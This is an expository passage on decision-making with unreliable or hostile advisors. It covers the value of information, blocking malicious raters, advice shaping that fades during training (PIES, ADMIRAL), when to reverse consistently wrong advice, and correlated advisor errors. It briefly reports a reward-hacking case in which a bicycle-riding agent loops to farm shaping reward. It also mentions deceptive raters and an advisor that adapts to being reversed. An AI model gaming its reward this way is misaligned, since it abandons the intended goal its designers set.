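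Free advice may still take effort to interpret. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), which studies decisions in which computation has a cost, reviews the value of information using a buyer who can choose a bond worth 1 or a stock worth 2/3 on average. Knowing which of two states the world is in would raise the buyer's expected payoff to 7/3, so knowing this is worth 4/3. If working it out costs more than that, the buyer should take the bond. In the doors example, reversing the advice adds at most 35 wins in 100, so interpreting a recommendation is worthwhile only if it costs less than about a third of a prize.

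Free advice can also discourage people from checking for themselves. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse people who receive AI advice and then decide how much more information to gather. In one example, a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient. Treatment helps a little if the patient is at low risk, helps a lot if the illness is severe, and does harm if the patient has a third condition. Without advice, the doctor would order tests. Some advice is decisive enough that tests no longer seem worth the effort, and the doctor's treatment decisions get worse on average. The effort saved is worth at least as much as the harm from the worse decisions, but the patient bears that harm. Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't make decisions worse in this way when there are only two possible states, as with two doors.

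The theorem also requires that the learner's actions not change the probabilities of the states, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes. An advisor who reacts to being used breaks this condition. The condition often fails in games, and more information can then lower a player's expected payoff. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that with three or more states and actions, learning something before a conversation can hurt the person receiving advice. The hostile advisor at the doors is a simpler case, since it starts telling the truth once it notices the learner reversing its advice.

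*Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) studies sellers who give away some information to sell more. If the free information raises the seller's expected revenue, the buyer's expected loss, measured before any purchase, is at least as large as the seller's gain. In one example, the seller can show the information directly to a judge, so the buyer can't avoid its effects by refusing to look.

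### Blocking suspicious advisors

If none of these exceptions applies, blocking an advisor can only remove information. Consider a rating system in which some advisors are honest, so that their ratings are related to the best choice, and others are malicious and choose their ratings to reveal as little as possible. The user knows how likely each advisor is to be honest. Suppose the user blocks everyone below some level of trust. For any two ratings R₁ and R₂ and best choice X,

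H(X | R₁, R₂) ≤ H(X | R₁),

which means that an extra rating never increases the user's average uncertainty. Blocking therefore can't make the system more robust, even against the worst attack, and it can make it less so.

Blocking an advisor loses nothing only if the advisor is so unlikely to be honest that deception can make its ratings worthless. If honest advisors always name the best of four equally likely directions, even the most effective deception can do this only when the chance of honesty is 25% or less. An advisor who is 70% likely to be malicious, and so 30% likely to be honest, is therefore still worth hearing.

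This result assumes that ratings are free and that the user can work out what every combination of them means. Many real systems use simpler rules. A majority vote among two advisors who are always right and three who are always wrong gives the wrong answer every round. Blocking the three would fix this, and so would reversing their votes, but a plain majority vote can't reverse votes.

If the user can consult only a few advisors, it makes sense to start with those most likely to be honest. Between two who seem equally honest, the newer one is the better choice. By CLUE's formula, a newcomer with no record and a veteran who was right 10 times out of 20 both have an estimated reliability of 0.5. One more correct rating raises the newcomer's estimate to 0.67 but the veteran's only to 0.52, so the user finds out sooner whether the newcomer is worth keeping.

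Ranking advisors by honesty makes sense only when the less honest ones try to be uninformative. An advisor known to be consistently wrong can be more useful than a moderately reliable one, as Ann was more useful than Ben. Such an advisor can also be more useful than a noisy one, as in TriTrust's walking task when comparisons were scarce.

### Letting the advice fade

A compromise is to use advice early in training and then phase it out. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) introduces one such method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). Many earlier methods turned advice into extra reward, which can distort the goal. In an example the paper cites, an agent that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a destination instead rode in a loop to collect the same extra reward repeatedly.

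PIES learns one set of action values, Q, from the task's rewards and another, A, from the advice. When it acts on what it has learned, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ξ A(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the agent relies on Q alone, so bad advice can slow its learning but not change the policy it eventually reaches.

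In one test, an agent had to cross a two-by-two grid while an advisor rewarded it for moving away from the goal. PIES still found the best route, but an earlier method that used extra reward did not. With good advice, PIES learned faster than an agent without an advisor, on a larger grid and in a task where a cart balances a pole. But Behboudian and colleagues chose how fast the advice faded to suit its quality. On the small grid, they set C, the number of episodes before the advice loses all influence, to 5 for the bad advisor and 50 for the good one. A designer who knows the advice is that bad could give it a negative weight instead.

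Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, provide a test for choosing how much to listen at the start. Their framework, ADMIRAL, is for several agents that learn in the same environment. Each agent takes its advisor's recommended action with a probability that falls steadily to zero. To set the initial probability, the designer first evaluates the advisor in a separate phase and calculates

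(reward with the advisor − reward with a random advisor) / (maximum reward − reward with a random advisor).

In a maze with two agents, the maximum total reward was 3,800. The total was 3,560 with the best advisor and 930 with a random one. The formula gives 0.92 for the best advisor, which the researchers rounded up to 1. A weaker advisor, with a total of 1,700, got 0.3, and the random advisor got 0.

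They then tried different starting values in Pommerman, a video game in which players try to blow each other up. With the best advisor, the agent did best at 0.9, the value the test had suggested. With the random advisor, the agent lost at first and recovered as the advice faded, but recovery took longer at higher starting values. At high values, its total score was still behind its opponent's after 300,000 games.

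The worst advisor was noisy, not consistently wrong. If an advisor led to less reward than a random one, the formula would give a negative number. A probability can't be negative, so ADMIRAL could only set the probability to zero and discard the advisor. But a negative result is a good reason to test whether reversing the advice would work.

Fading suits tasks in which the agent can eventually do without the advice, such as learning a route through a maze. In the door game, however, the prize moves every round, so each recommendation contains new information. Once an agent has stopped using the advice, it wins only what it could have won alone.

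### When reversing pays

Let q be the probability that the advisor with the 95% error rate hasn't changed. If the learner reverses the advice, it wins with probability

0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q.

Reversing the advice is better than relying on the learner's own accuracy of 0.6 only if q is above 0.55/0.9, or 0.61. Following the advice is better only if q is below 0.39. Between those values, the learner should ignore the advisor. Combining the advice with the learner's own evidence doesn't change these limits if the two make independent errors, because with two equally likely doors the learner does best to follow the more reliable source whenever they disagree.

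A mistaken reversal may be worse than an ordinary error, for example if the learner has acted against a correct warning. Suppose an ordinary error costs 1 and a wrong choice made by reversing costs c. Ignoring the advisor costs 0.4 per round on average, and reversing costs c(0.95 − 0.9q). Reversing therefore pays only if

q > (0.95 − 0.4/c) / 0.9.

| Cost of a wrong reversal | q must be above | Verified mistakes needed, from even odds | Rounds until the next check |
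|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | Never pays | – | – |

Each verified mistake multiplies the odds that the old pattern holds by 19, which gives the third column. For the last column, the learner starts from even odds and has just verified two mistakes, and the advisor then has a 1% chance of changing in each round. When a wrong reversal is eight times as bad as an ordinary error, reversing has no advantage even if the old pattern certainly holds, because the advisor is still right once in 20 rounds. The expected loss from reversing is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, the same as from ignoring the advisor.

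### An order of decisions

Based on these figures, it seems better to test the advisor before choosing a response. When reversing and following the advice are equally likely to be right, the learner can't do better than the 60 wins in 100 it gets on its own. After one verified case, it can be 95% confident which to do, and it wins an average of 90.5 in 100 as long as the pattern lasts.

One case is enough only because this learner already knows that the advisor is either 95% wrong or 95% right. Without that knowledge, the learner needs more cases and an error rate clearly above 50%. Reversing the advice helps only if the advisor is wrong more than 60% of the time, because the learner is right 60% of the time without the advisor. An advisor who is wrong 60% of the time will be wrong on at least 14 of 20 verified cases about a quarter of the time, but on at least 17 only 1.6% of the time. If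 the learner requires 17 mistakes, an advisor who is wrong 95% of the time will nearly always qualify. However, an advisor who is wrong 75% of the time will qualify only 23% of the time, even though their advice would be worth reversing.

Once an advisor has qualified, the learner should start by reversing the advice only on decisions where a wrong reversal does little more harm than any other error. It needs more evidence for higher-stakes decisions, and above some level of potential harm it should not reverse the advice at all. It also has to keep checking the advisor, and the table shows that higher stakes require much more frequent checks. A learner that sees the result of every round can do this without extra work, but one that must spend resources to verify each answer should count them when deciding whether to use the advisor.

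If the checks stop supporting the reversal, the learner should go back to ignoring the advisor rather than switching straight to following. Starting from even odds, one verified mistake and one verified correct answer bring q back to 0.5, where neither following nor reversing helps. Ignoring the advisor is also safer if the advisor may be hostile and able to predict the learner's rule.

### Advisors who share a source of error

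Consistently wrong advisors are less useful than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. The 25 advisors who were each wrong 60% of the time gave the learner about 85 wins in 100 only because their errors were independent. Suppose instead that they get their answers from five websites, with five advisors repeating each one. The learner then effectively has only five advisors and wins 68 times in 100. If all 25 repeat the same website, the learner wins 60 times.

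Overlap is usually less complete than this. If the errors of every two advisors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, 25 advisors are worth 4.3 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth just under five. Finding one advisor with a different source would help more than adding hundreds with the same one.

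A learner that overlooks how much its advisors' errors overlap will be too confident. Suppose five advisors, each wrong 95% of the time, all say "left". If their errors are independent, the odds that the prize is on the right are 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, to 1. If they all repeat one source, the odds are 19 to 1. A learner that wrongly assumes independence might do the opposite of what they advise even where a mistake would be a thousand times as harmful as usual. People can make a similar error when they combine an AI's advice with their own judgement based on the same information. Researchers call this correlation neglect, and Chen and colleagues mention it among the problems that others have studied in how people use AI.

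Advisors with a common source can also change together. If five programs read a sensor whose signal is reversed, one repair will make all five correct. They will agree before and after the repair, so their agreement doesn't show that they are still wrong, but checking one program's answer tests all five.

The learner can also use verified cases to detect the overlap. If two advisors are each wrong 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be right in about 4 cases out of 100. If both are right in 20, they are right in exactly the same cases, and the learner should count them as one advisor.
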